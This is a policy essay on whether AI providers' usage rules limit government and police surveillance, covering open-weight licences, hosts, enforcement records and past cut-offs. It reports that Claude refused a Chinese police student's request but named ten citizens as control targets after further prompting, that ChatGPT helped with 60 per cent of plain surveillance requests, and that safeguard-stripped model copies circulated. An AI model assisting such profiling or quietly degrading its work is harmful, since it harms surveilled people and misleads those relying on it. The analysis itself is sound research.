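None of these texts specifies how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". An agency that uses a model to look into 50 suspects every working day will investigate about 12,500 people in a year, each for a particular reason. Suppose it instead runs a single search through the movements of a million phones and finds three that were near two protests. It learns only three names, but it has searched the movements of hundreds of thousands of people whom nobody suspected of anything. Most people worried about mass surveillance would object more to the single search. A clause could therefore ban searches of personal data about people whom the agency has no individual reason to suspect.

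OpenAI's principles rely on the words "unauthorized or unconstrained" instead. They might allow the search of a million phones if a statute authorised it and a rule limited how long the agency could keep the results. But they separately rule out using AI to punish people for exercising their rights, so OpenAI could still object if the agency was looking for protesters to retaliate against.

"Domestic" can refer to people's location or their nationality. In American surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is, roughly, a citizen or a permanent resident. A foreign student in Denver usually isn't one, so the wording of OpenAI's contract may not protect the student. OpenAI's principles do cover the student, because they apply to everyone within a government's jurisdiction. The difference would matter most in a contract with an immigration agency, since many of the people it watches are neither citizens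 nor permanent residents.

The word "lawful" permits the most when an agency buys data, because American law often treats purchased data differently from data the agency demands. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have since bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, reasoning that *Carpenter* doesn't cover purchases. Until recently, staff could follow up on only a small part of what they bought. A language model can combine location data with court records and social-media posts to describe the life of everyone in the data. Amodei meant this kind of change when he said that existing law wasn't written for AI.

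OpenAI says its Pentagon deal covers domestic mass surveillance. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) describes a shared understanding that the Pentagon won't use OpenAI's models for this purpose, including by analysing commercially available information. The post argues that people had paid too much attention to the contract's exact wording and that execution matters more. A shared understanding helps while both sides remember it and want to keep it. If they fall out or the officials change, OpenAI can show a court only the contract's wording.

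The agency's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. If a programme is secret, the people under surveillance can't challenge it, so a court may not hear the question for years. In the meantime, an all-lawful-uses clause binds the provider to the agency's interpretation. The clause also permits any use that Congress later legalises, unless the contract refers to the law as it stood at signing.

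### The case for the Pentagon

The government's position is stronger than Hegseth's and Trump's insults made it look. Elected officials are accountable for national defence, and Congress and the courts already limit surveillance. The Pentagon doesn't let a truck's maker decide where soldiers may drive it, and officials can reasonably object to a model's maker having that kind of control. This is the general democratic objection to refusing lawful uses, and it is stronger in a war, when delay can get people killed.

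Vague limits are also hard to follow. Under the two bans, a commander who wanted to search a large file containing some Americans' data would have to guess whether Anthropic considered that "mass surveillance". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. No military could accept that during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions, and Amodei denied trying to limit the military's use case by case. But the Pentagon had reason to want to know in advance which uses were allowed.

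The government's best argument is about future models. Anthropic can't change an installed model, but it trains the next one, and the Pentagon can't stay forever on an old version "trapped in amber", as the D.C. Circuit put it. A company that believes a use is wrong might train the next model to refuse it or do it badly. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The Pentagon tests each model before installing it, which would probably reveal plain refusals, but nobody can test every situation that might come up in a war.

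An incident in 2025 shows that the worry has some basis, though nobody acted in bad faith. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but an official planning the next operation might still have wondered what would happen if the company did object.

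These arguments justify buying from another supplier, and perhaps removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, but not making the housing regulator stop using it or forbidding a defence contractor to use it for payroll. The concern about opaque models applies equally to OpenAI and xAI, as the government conceded. Hegseth weakened the claim that Anthropic wanted a "veto" when he told the company how many other vendors the Pentagon had, since a supplier that the customer can replace has no veto.

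The Pentagon could have protected itself with ordinary contract terms, such as six months' notice before any new restriction, a promise that Anthropic would disclose anything it trained a model to refuse, and a list of agreed examples of what does and doesn't count as mass surveillance. OpenAI's critics also asked for more precision, so clearer clauses would have served both sides.

### When the customer is a city police force

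A city police department can also ask for an all-lawful-uses clause, but it has much less power to punish a refusal. It can't use the two supply-chain statutes or the Defense Production Act, which give their powers to federal officials. It can only buy from another company, and losing its business would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic. Fear of being treated as Anthropic was is therefore a poor reason for a developer to give a city whatever it asks for.

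The First Amendment can also protect government contractors from retaliation for their speech, though courts must weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Supreme Court held this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case that Lin cites, in which a Kansas rubbish collector lost a county contract after criticising the county's commissioners. A city may therefore drop a supplier for refusing to allow predictive policing, but generally not because its chief executive wrote a newspaper article against the practice. When a company does both, the city will say that it acted because of the refusal, and a court will have to examine evidence of the city's motive, such as emails.

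In most American cities, a provider that signed an all-lawful-uses clause without reservations would also have agreed to let the department make the ranked list of people in case C. The provider should instead offer "all lawful uses except the following" and include ranking people among the exceptions.

Tailored terms can also loosen a general policy where it is too strict. Anthropic's general policy probably forbids case B, the model that ranks tips, but the company could use its clause on governmental customers to allow a well-tested version that limits how long a tip can wait. The department should sign the terms even if an integrator builds the product, because the clause is written for governments and the department controls how long tips wait. Case A, the report-writing model, probably needs no such exception.

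Providers have less reason to keep exceptions secret when the customer is a city. A police department's software is rarely classified, and the public can often get the contract through a records request. A provider could publish each exception with the department's name, the permitted use, the conditions and an end date. Residents could then object before the exception came up for renewal, and other departments could see what they would have to promise to get the same terms. Neither Anthropic in its policy nor OpenAI in its principles promises to publish such a list.

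## Models with downloadable weights

A police department that dislikes a provider's conditions can download a model instead. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to copy, usually on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. After that, the developer can't see who runs the model or what they train it to do, and can't switch it off. The developer still has a licence to enforce and a brand name to protect, and it decides what to release next.

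### How many open models restrict their use

Most of the popular open-weight models come with no acceptable-use policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They recorded each model's licence, looked for an acceptable-use policy, and searched the model cards for safety terms based on a list of risks from NIST, the American standards agency.

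Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 came with a use policy. Permissive licences, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, covered 307 models. A model's developer predicted how many safety terms its card contained, but its popularity did not.

The count of 106 leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, and it can hardly bind customers who never see it. Including these models would nearly double the total.

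### What the licences let police do

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has no clause that names policing or surveillance. The nearest one bans collecting, processing or inferring private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. An American police department usually has a legal right to process its own incident reports, so the clause would rarely prevent case C, the model that ranks people. Meta's rule against discrimination covers jobs, credit, housing and essential services, but not police decisions about whom to watch. In contrast, the policy bans military use and espionage outright.

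The strictest clause on policing is in the "responsible AI licences", or RAILs. BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote one for its 2022 language model, BLOOM. It bans generating information for use in law enforcement, the administration of justice, or immigration and asylum procedures, and cites as an example predicting that someone will commit a crime. Read literally, it forbids the report-writing model in case A as well as case C.

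Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must include the same restrictions in an enforceable agreement. An integrator that tuned BLOOM for case C would therefore have to sell the product under a contract that forbids the police department from using it. Some people who tune Llama also pass on its rules. For example, the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a model built on Llama 2, repeats Meta's text with the name changed.

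DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attached a similar list to its licence agreement. It added a ban on military use and left out the clause on law enforcement. It kept a ban on harming people because of their social behaviour or predicted characteristics, which would probably cover case C. Chae and colleagues found this agreement on DeepSeek's non-distilled models. Distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's answers, carried the MIT licence and the terms of the model DeepSeek had built them on.

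Google's policy for its Gemma models, which is separate from their licence, bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. A police department could argue that sorting its own old reports doesn't track anyone.

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences do not restrict how a model is used. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude a field of activity, so a licence that bans police work isn't open source by that definition. Companies with strict rules for their hosted services have also released models under permissive licences. Klyman's *Foundation Models Without Acceptable Use Policies* lists Microsoft's Phi-2, which came with the MIT licence. That licence does not include the ban on facial recognition by American police that Microsoft applies to its own services.

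### The strongest open models of late 2026

Llama is no longer among the leading open-weight models. When Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it compared Ergo with six other open models, none of them a Llama (Amazon, 2026).

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest of the six. Moonshot released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison noted in October that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked the model above GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, 2026).

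Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Its licence, set out in *Kimi-K3*, has only one condition on how people use the model, which is that they follow applicable laws and regulations. Any police force that downloads Kimi K3 therefore gets the same freedom that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, without having to negotiate. The model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has its own licence.

The other conditions protect Moonshot's business. A company that sells access to language models, whether to run or fine-tune them, needs a separate agreement to use Kimi K3 commercially if its corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use.

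According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon's use policy for Ergo requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users when the model affects important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Amazon also says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which include many police systems. This statement is more a disclaimer than a ban, because anyone can still build such a system at their own risk.

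Several other capable models have permissive licences. Willison lists GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai under the MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and Tencent's Hy3 under Apache 2.0.

### Meta's exception for American national security

In November 2024, Meta made Llama available to American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had fine-tuned an older Llama model into a military chatbot. Meta called that use unauthorised, but could not withdraw copies of the weights that had already been downloaded.

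*Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* pointed out that Meta's decision to let military agencies use Llama appeared to contradict its own policy. The first examples were mild. According to *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model*, Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. But national security also includes intelligence work, which is hard to separate from the espionage that Meta bans.

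A developer can waive its own rules for chosen users, so the exception is probably valid. But the policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, still bans military use and espionage and mentions no exception for the United States. Permission mattered to Lockheed Martin because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without it.

### Who could enforce a licence

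Normally only the developer could sue over a breach of the licence. The people on the list in case C are not parties to it, and a court would be unlikely to treat them as its intended beneficiaries.

The developer would first have to learn of the breach. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations, but outsiders seldom know which model a police department runs. Klyman reported that in 2023, only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies.

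To win a contract claim, the developer has to show that the department accepted the terms. Meta asks people to accept them before downloading Llama from its official Hugging Face page, but a department may get its copy from an integrator without that step. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an American appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller's website had merely linked to. ConductAtlas' *Meta · Llama Community License Agreement* points out that Meta could change its use policy without formally amending the Llama 3 licence, and that the licence doesn't specify whether users will be notified. A court might also not enforce a ban that Meta added after the download.

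Even if the developer wins, it may not get much money, because American courts usually base awards on the loss that a breach causes, and a developer that gives its model away has lost almost nothing.

Copyright could offer a stronger remedy. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright, so the owner can ask a court to order the user to stop. But copyright protects the work of human authors, and a model's weights are set by a training program. Chae and colleagues therefore think weights are less likely to qualify for protection than source code, although there is no settled precedent. The American rulings they cite concern software and websites, not models. If the user is a federal agency such as ICE, the owner of a valid copyright could win only money, because federal law doesn't let courts order the government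 to stop.

A use policy is even harder to enforce when the model also has a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the model, so Alibaba would struggle to enforce its Qwen policy against someone who has followed Apache's terms.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of the Apache 2.0 license rewritten for AI models. It would include the use policy, cover rights other than copyright, and say what people may do with the model's output. A standard "safety card" would list which other models had influenced the new one and describe how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. Hugging Face and similar sites would make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, and could remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

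Requiring downloaders to accept the licence would fix the weakest part of a contract claim, at least against the person who downloads the model. The other proposals would do less about police products. A safety card describes a model at release, while the harm in case C comes from what the integrator does afterwards. The department would have no reason to publish a model tuned on its own reports, so Hugging Face would have nothing to remove. And many developers choose permissive licences because they don't want to restrict anyone.

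### The name and the next release

A developer can control the use of its name more easily than the use of its weights. Meta forbids people to present the output of harmful or unlawful tools as associated with Meta or Llama. Trademark law would help Meta against an integrator that falsely advertised Meta's approval, but the integrator could correct its advertising and keep selling the same product.

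If a report-writing tool built on Kimi K3 earned more than $20 million a month, Moonshot would require the tool's maker to show the model's name on the screen. A defence lawyer could then find out which model had drafted a report.

The developer has the most control before it releases the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the amount of hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before release. That may work for a skill that depends on specialised material. Case C needs only the ability to read reports and notice patterns, and a developer can't remove that without ruining the model. The developer could train the model to refuse to rank people, but customers can train the refusal away. KIberblick reported that versions of Ergo with its safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face a day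 after Amazon released the model.

A developer can also withhold the weights of its next model. Alibaba did this with Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026, then decided to release the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max in July. Withholding a new model's weights does not affect the copies of older models that people already have.

### When a host tunes someone else's model

An integrator that downloads a model may still need to rent computers to tune it. The integrator can use a host's tuning service or rent bare machines and run the training itself.

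| Arrangement | Whose terms apply | What the host can see | What the host can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host's tuning service | The host's, and sometimes the developer's too | The training file and the tuned model | Ask about the purpose, check the data, refuse the job, suspend use |
| Rented machines | The host's general terms; the developer's licence binds the customer | Who is paying and how many machine-hours they use | Ask about the purpose, end the rental |
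| Department's own servers | The developer's licence | No host is involved | No host is involved |

A host that runs a tuning service can apply its own policy whatever the developer's licence permits, as Microsoft does with its code of conduct. AWS's terms replace Ergo's open licence on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*. Claude, which isn't an open model, also comes with Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

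The host of a tuning service can make nearly all the checks that the developer of a closed model would make, and it should, because the developer of an open model usually doesn't know the customer exists. The host also needs its own rule against ranking people, because a model under Apache 2.0 comes with no use restrictions for the host to pass on.

Rented machines are harder to supervise. An earlier version of AWS's terms made customers responsible for following the licences of any software they ran, and allowed AWS to ask them to remove content that broke the law, infringed someone's rights or violated AWS's policies. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that AWS's acceptable-use policy, which also binds police customers, prohibits "any illegal or fraudulent activity", but the list in case C is neither illegal nor fraudulent in most American cities. Customers of AWS's AI services must also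 follow its Responsible AI Policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Responsible AI Policy Incorporation*, though renting a plain server may not count as using an AI service.

Few customers would let a host search their disks. But the host can ask a known police contractor for the same contract and sample output that a tuning service would request, and end the rental if they turn out to be false. By then, the contractor may have copied the tuned weights elsewhere.

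Developers could require the companies that host their models to check their customers. Moonshot and Amazon both require a separate agreement from companies that sell hosted access to their open models and have group revenue above $20 million a year. According to the blog Interconnected, almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed Moonshot's threshold, which it calls "comically low". Moonshot and Amazon could make customer checks a condition of the agreement. Both companies probably had money in mind when they set the threshold, since it depends on revenue rather than risk. A host that only rents out machines would not need the agreement.

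### Case C on the department's own servers

Suppose every host turns down the integrator in case C. It downloads Qwen 3.8 27B, whose Apache licence doesn't restrict use, and installs it on a server in the police department's basement. The model has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, so they fit on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The integrator uses LoRA, which adds few weights. Five passes through the 40,000 incident reports then take at most:

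6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10⁸) = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The job takes about 11 hours at 40 per cent of the chip's full speed. Alibaba never learns of it, and Hugging Face sees one download among many. No provider reads the training file or asks who is on the list.

The same law applies to a downloaded model as to a hosted service, so the product is probably still illegal in the EU. In most American cities, only a provider's policy would have forbidden the list, and there is no such policy here.

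One advantage of a police department keeping the model on its own servers is that the names of victims and witnesses never leave the department. A hospital might tune a model locally for the same reason, so a general ban on local tuning would be a bad idea.

The city council can set the conditions that a provider would otherwise set. It could refuse to pay for any product that ranks people. If it approves the purchase, it should require the department to name the base model, keep the training file and every list, and let an outside auditor check how many victims and witnesses the model ranked near the top. Without these requirements, the department could delete each list once officers have used it, and no outside company would have a copy.

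## Whether restrictions change what is deployed

In case C, which is invented, the police department still got its ranked list of people after every host refused, because the integrator could download a model and tune it without a host. Real providers publish their rules and sometimes describe the accounts they ban, but they rarely know what a banned customer did next.

### What would count as evidence

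Enforcement changes what an agency uses only if people know about the rule, the provider notices violations and acts on them, and the agency ends up with something different from what it would have used without the rule. Evidence about one of these steps is weak evidence about the others. For example, Klyman's count of the uses that 30 developers banned shows only that the rules existed.

Even decent enforcement can have a small effect, because some banned products escape at each step. Suppose a host detects half of the banned products on its service and acts against 80 per cent of those, and 70 per cent of the customers it cuts off find an equivalent elsewhere. Enforcement then stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12 per cent of the banned products. Perfect detection would raise this to 24 per cent. Halving the share of customers who find a substitute would instead raise it to 26 per cent, so the availability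 of substitutes matters at least as much as detection.

A rule can also work without enforcement. An integrator that reads Anthropic's ban on predictive policing may drop case C from its plans, and nobody will record the decision. But a department that never wanted a ranked list will also comply, even though the rule hasn't changed what it does. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare the department with itself before the rule, or with similar departments that the rule doesn't affect.

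### Accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic banned

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. The operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. One of them also used ChatGPT to fix the tool's code.

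OpenAI detected the breach and banned the accounts, but it saw no sign that the tool ran on its models. The tool's code mostly called a small version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the tool. The ban therefore cut off help with programming and copywriting, but the model that would do the monitoring remained available. OpenAI also banned accounts over another social-media monitoring project and over a proposal to track Uyghurs' travel and compare it with police records, according to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*. It couldn't verify whether any Chinese government body had used that second monitoring tool.

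The fullest public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes at least eight surveillance operations, most of them linked to governments, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved in all of them. In the most encouraging case, the company stopped a commercial platform for profiling social-media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf during its pilot. Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups, had reached real targets, but the platform's maker could still have continued with another model.

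In Mali, a single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to write the software for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant removed the check for a warrant at the operator's request. The agency runs the system on its own machines, using models other than Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban disrupted the consultant's design work but not the deployment.

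Anthropic also reports that its safeguards worked unevenly before it found the accounts. When a Chinese police academy student asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, Claude refused, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets for control. In Iran, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the software for doing so. Anthropic eventually caught all of these cases, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them because the number it missed is unknown.

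Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that Anthropic had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or enforcement caused them too much trouble. Klein is in a position to see this directly, so his account is good evidence that substitution happens. It doesn't establish how often, because Anthropic can follow a banned user only through the traces the user leaves elsewhere.

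These cases also differ from the sale of a lawful police product. The Malian system was designed to evade a legal requirement for a court order, and Anthropic's rules on supported countries already excluded the Iranian users. An American police contractor would have no reason to hide and so would be easier to find, but it would also be a paying customer with a contract and perhaps a lawyer. The nearest public example is Anthropic's reported refusal of contractors for federal law-enforcement agencies in 2025, but what those contractors used instead isn't publicly known.

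### How much companies disclose about enforcement

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scored ten AI developers on how much they disclosed. Its criteria included whether a company disclosed how it enforced its usage policy, told users why it had acted against them, and let them appeal. Klyman reported that only three of the ten explained how they enforced their policies.

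*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies and includes five questions about their acceptable-use policies. All 13 earned credit on two of these, for disclosing who may use their models and for what. The other three concern enforcement methods, how often companies enforce their policies (a new question), and differences between regions. Each company's score on the five questions therefore limits how much it can have disclosed about enforcement.

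| Score on acceptable-use policy | Companies | Disclosure of enforcement methods and statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Anthropic | Both |
| 80% | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | At least one |
| 60% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | At most one |
| 40% | Meta | Neither |

At least seven of the 13 companies did not disclose both how and how often they enforced their rules. Microsoft, which hosts many of the models that integrators tune, declined to take part.

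Companies reveal much less about their customers than about their rules. They scored an average of 69 per cent for acceptable-use policies but 29 per cent for questions about impact, one of which asked for each company's five largest government contracts. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company has enforced a policing rule or has had no police customers.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Companies may have become more secretive, but the researchers also made the index harder, and 55 of its 100 questions were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

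A company can earn full marks by publishing a total of banned accounts in which spammers far outnumber police contractors, so full marks don't show that enforcement works. To learn anything about lawful surveillance, a reader would need to know how many police and surveillance customers a provider refused, cut off or made change their product.

### What ChatGPT does with a plain request

A model may also enforce a policy itself by refusing requests. Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* with 110 prompts in seven categories, including camera networks, tracking individuals, writing surveillance code and inferring private traits. Fifty-five were plain requests that an ordinary user might type, and ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of them (60 per cent).

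The model was most likely to help when the request sounded like engineering. It answered six of seven requests about physical infrastructure, including a design for matching faces from 500 cameras at once, and all four that combined several kinds of surveillance. It answered only two of seven about automated monitoring, such as a system that follows activists and recommends action against them. Fewer than half of the responses to plain requests mentioned any law, policy or ethical concern.

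Hussain and Vincent warn against generalising from the 60 per cent figure because they chose the prompts to explore what ChatGPT might produce, not to represent what people ask. They tested one chatbot through its public website between 2 March and 17 May 2026 and ran each plain prompt by itself once. OpenAI didn't disclose which version of the model answered. One person labelled each answer yes or no, without rating how severe or useful it was.

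Some of the answers may not have broken OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT helped with a request for hidden microphones in a flat, which is hard to excuse, but it also helped with a network of licence-plate readers, which a city can lawfully plan. The researchers used a new session without an account each time, so the test couldn't show whether OpenAI's monitoring would have caught a customer who made such requests for months.

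The study is reasonably strong evidence that refusals were an unreliable barrier in the spring of 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether they changed what was deployed. The researchers concede that much of the information is probably available elsewhere and that a skilled surveillance engineer might manage without ChatGPT. They expect its help to matter more to people and governments with less expertise, which is plausible, but they haven't compared ChatGPT with a web search.

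### The 2020 halts on facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew from police facial recognition within four days. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition face-matching service for a year on 10 June, and Microsoft promised the next day not to sell the technology to police until there was a national law. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021.

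The companies had few deployments to halt. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police departments. Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had used Rekognition since 2017 to compare pictures of suspects with jail photographs. The office stopped using it after Amazon's announcement, which is the clearest known effect of the three decisions.

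Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus held most of the police market, and they kept selling. Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of photographs copied from the internet, also kept selling. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police.

BuzzFeed News reported that staff at 1,803 public agencies had used or tried Clearview before February 2020, months before the halts, so the dates don't fit well with the idea that the halts drove police to Clearview. Clearview had offered free trials, and its huge collection of photographs gave police a reason to want it regardless of what Amazon did.

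No national count exists of police face searches before and after June 2020, so nobody can say with confidence whether the halts reduced them. The halts may have prevented later sales, since Amazon and Microsoft could have become much bigger suppliers. They may also have done some harm. If a department moved from Rekognition to Clearview, it went from searching people who had been in the local jail to searching anyone with a photograph online. The harm from the substitute, H′, would then be larger than the original harm, H.

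The companies' promises were also narrower than they sounded. In 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometric system that would include face matching. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose facial recognition.

Microsoft declined to explain why it added a worldwide ban on live facial recognition with police mobile cameras to the rules for its OpenAI service, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition*. No police force is known to have used a GPT model for this, so the ban may have prevented a future product without ending a current one.

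### Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200

An Israeli case is better documented both before and after the restriction. From 2022, Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, reportedly stored intercepted phone calls between Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, according to Berger (2025) in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, which draws on an investigation by the Guardian and +972 Magazine.

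Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited this type of use, but the company struggled to detect it. Its first review missed the use, and the second began only after the Guardian's article of 6 August. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Smith (2025) thanked the newspaper and explained that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't see because of its own privacy commitments.

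The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the use of Dutch storage and AI services. Any host that promises confidentiality may likewise be able to learn from bills and sales messages what it has agreed not to read. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

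By then, most or all of the recordings were probably gone. The unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to Guardian reporting quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. This is technically plausible, because a single 100-gigabit line could carry 11,500 terabytes in about 11 days, and an army could use several. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, but neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian, so the destination is unconfirmed.

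Nobody independent has measured the effect on surveillance. Berger cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said they had backed up the data and the military's operations were undamaged. The officials had a strong incentive to play down the loss. Analysts cited in Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) thought the move might make analysis less efficient for a while but was unlikely to paralyse the unit's intelligence work. Campaigners against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military complained to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), that Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit and left most of its contract with the military in place.

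A later court case suggests that the cut-off caused some disruption. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom American prosecutors accuse of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that Microsoft's restrictions are complicating the prosecution. A single news report about a defendant's request is weak evidence, but if the report is right, the transfer was less smooth than the officials claimed, and a restriction on surveillance can hinder a criminal trial.

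The unit apparently moved its data weeks before Microsoft cut off the service, so the newspaper article, or fear of what Microsoft would do next, probably prompted the transfer, rather than the cut-off. The cut-off did stop the unit from coming back and took away some AI services. It is therefore fairly certain that Microsoft's decision changed which company served the unit, but there is little evidence that it reduced scrutiny of Palestinians' calls.

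An earlier refusal might have achieved more. Intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 turned to Microsoft because its own servers could not store a whole population's calls. If Microsoft had refused in 2022, the unit would at least have needed time to find somewhere else to store them, although Amazon and Google already had cloud contracts with the Israeli government. By the time Microsoft did refuse, three years later, the unit had a working system to copy.

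The same applies to a hosted fine-tuned model, except that if the host suspends the integrator in case C, the integrator usually loses the tuned weights because it can't download them. It still has the 40,000 incident reports and can tune another model for about $100 in computing. Testing the new model and connecting it to the department's software will cost more, so the suspension causes a delay rather than a permanent loss.

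The case also changed Microsoft's own procedures. In June 2026, the company announced stricter human-rights checks on its dealings with security agencies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to the Hebrew news report *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026). If these changes lead Microsoft to refuse such work at the start, they could affect more deployments than the cut-off did. There are no published figures yet on how many contracts they have altered.

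### Public pressure, local bans and purchasing rules

Pressure on a product's maker can change the product faster than a model provider's policy can. Flock Safety, best known for its licence-plate readers, also sells microphones that detect gunshots. In October 2025, EFF warned that Flock was introducing a feature to detect human distress, which Flock first advertised as detecting "screaming". In July 2026, Flock announced it was removing the feature after "careful consideration and community consultation".

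Guariglia (2026), writing for EFF, calls this a victory for public pressure. EFF had campaigned against the feature, so it has an interest in that explanation, but Flock's own statement partly supports it. Flock had also mentioned EFF's objection in a blog post defending its products, so the company knew about it.

Flock may have had other reasons. Guariglia points out that eavesdropping laws would make such listening illegal in several states, and Flock's lawyers may have reached the same conclusion. The pilot, whose results Flock hasn't published, may also have produced too many false alarms or attracted too few customers. Pressure probably contributed to the decision, but it is impossible to tell whether it was enough on its own.

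The effect on deployment is clearer than the cause. Flock withdrew the feature from every customer at once, and no city could get it from another reseller. But the microphones are still on the streets, and Flock could restore the feature with a software update. A rival could also offer a similar feature.

Local bans apply to the police, not the supplier, so a department can't avoid them by changing vendors, but it can ask another agency to run a face search. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, did so in 2020. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that San Francisco's police had since asked other agencies for at least five face searches, and that Austin's had received results from at least 13.

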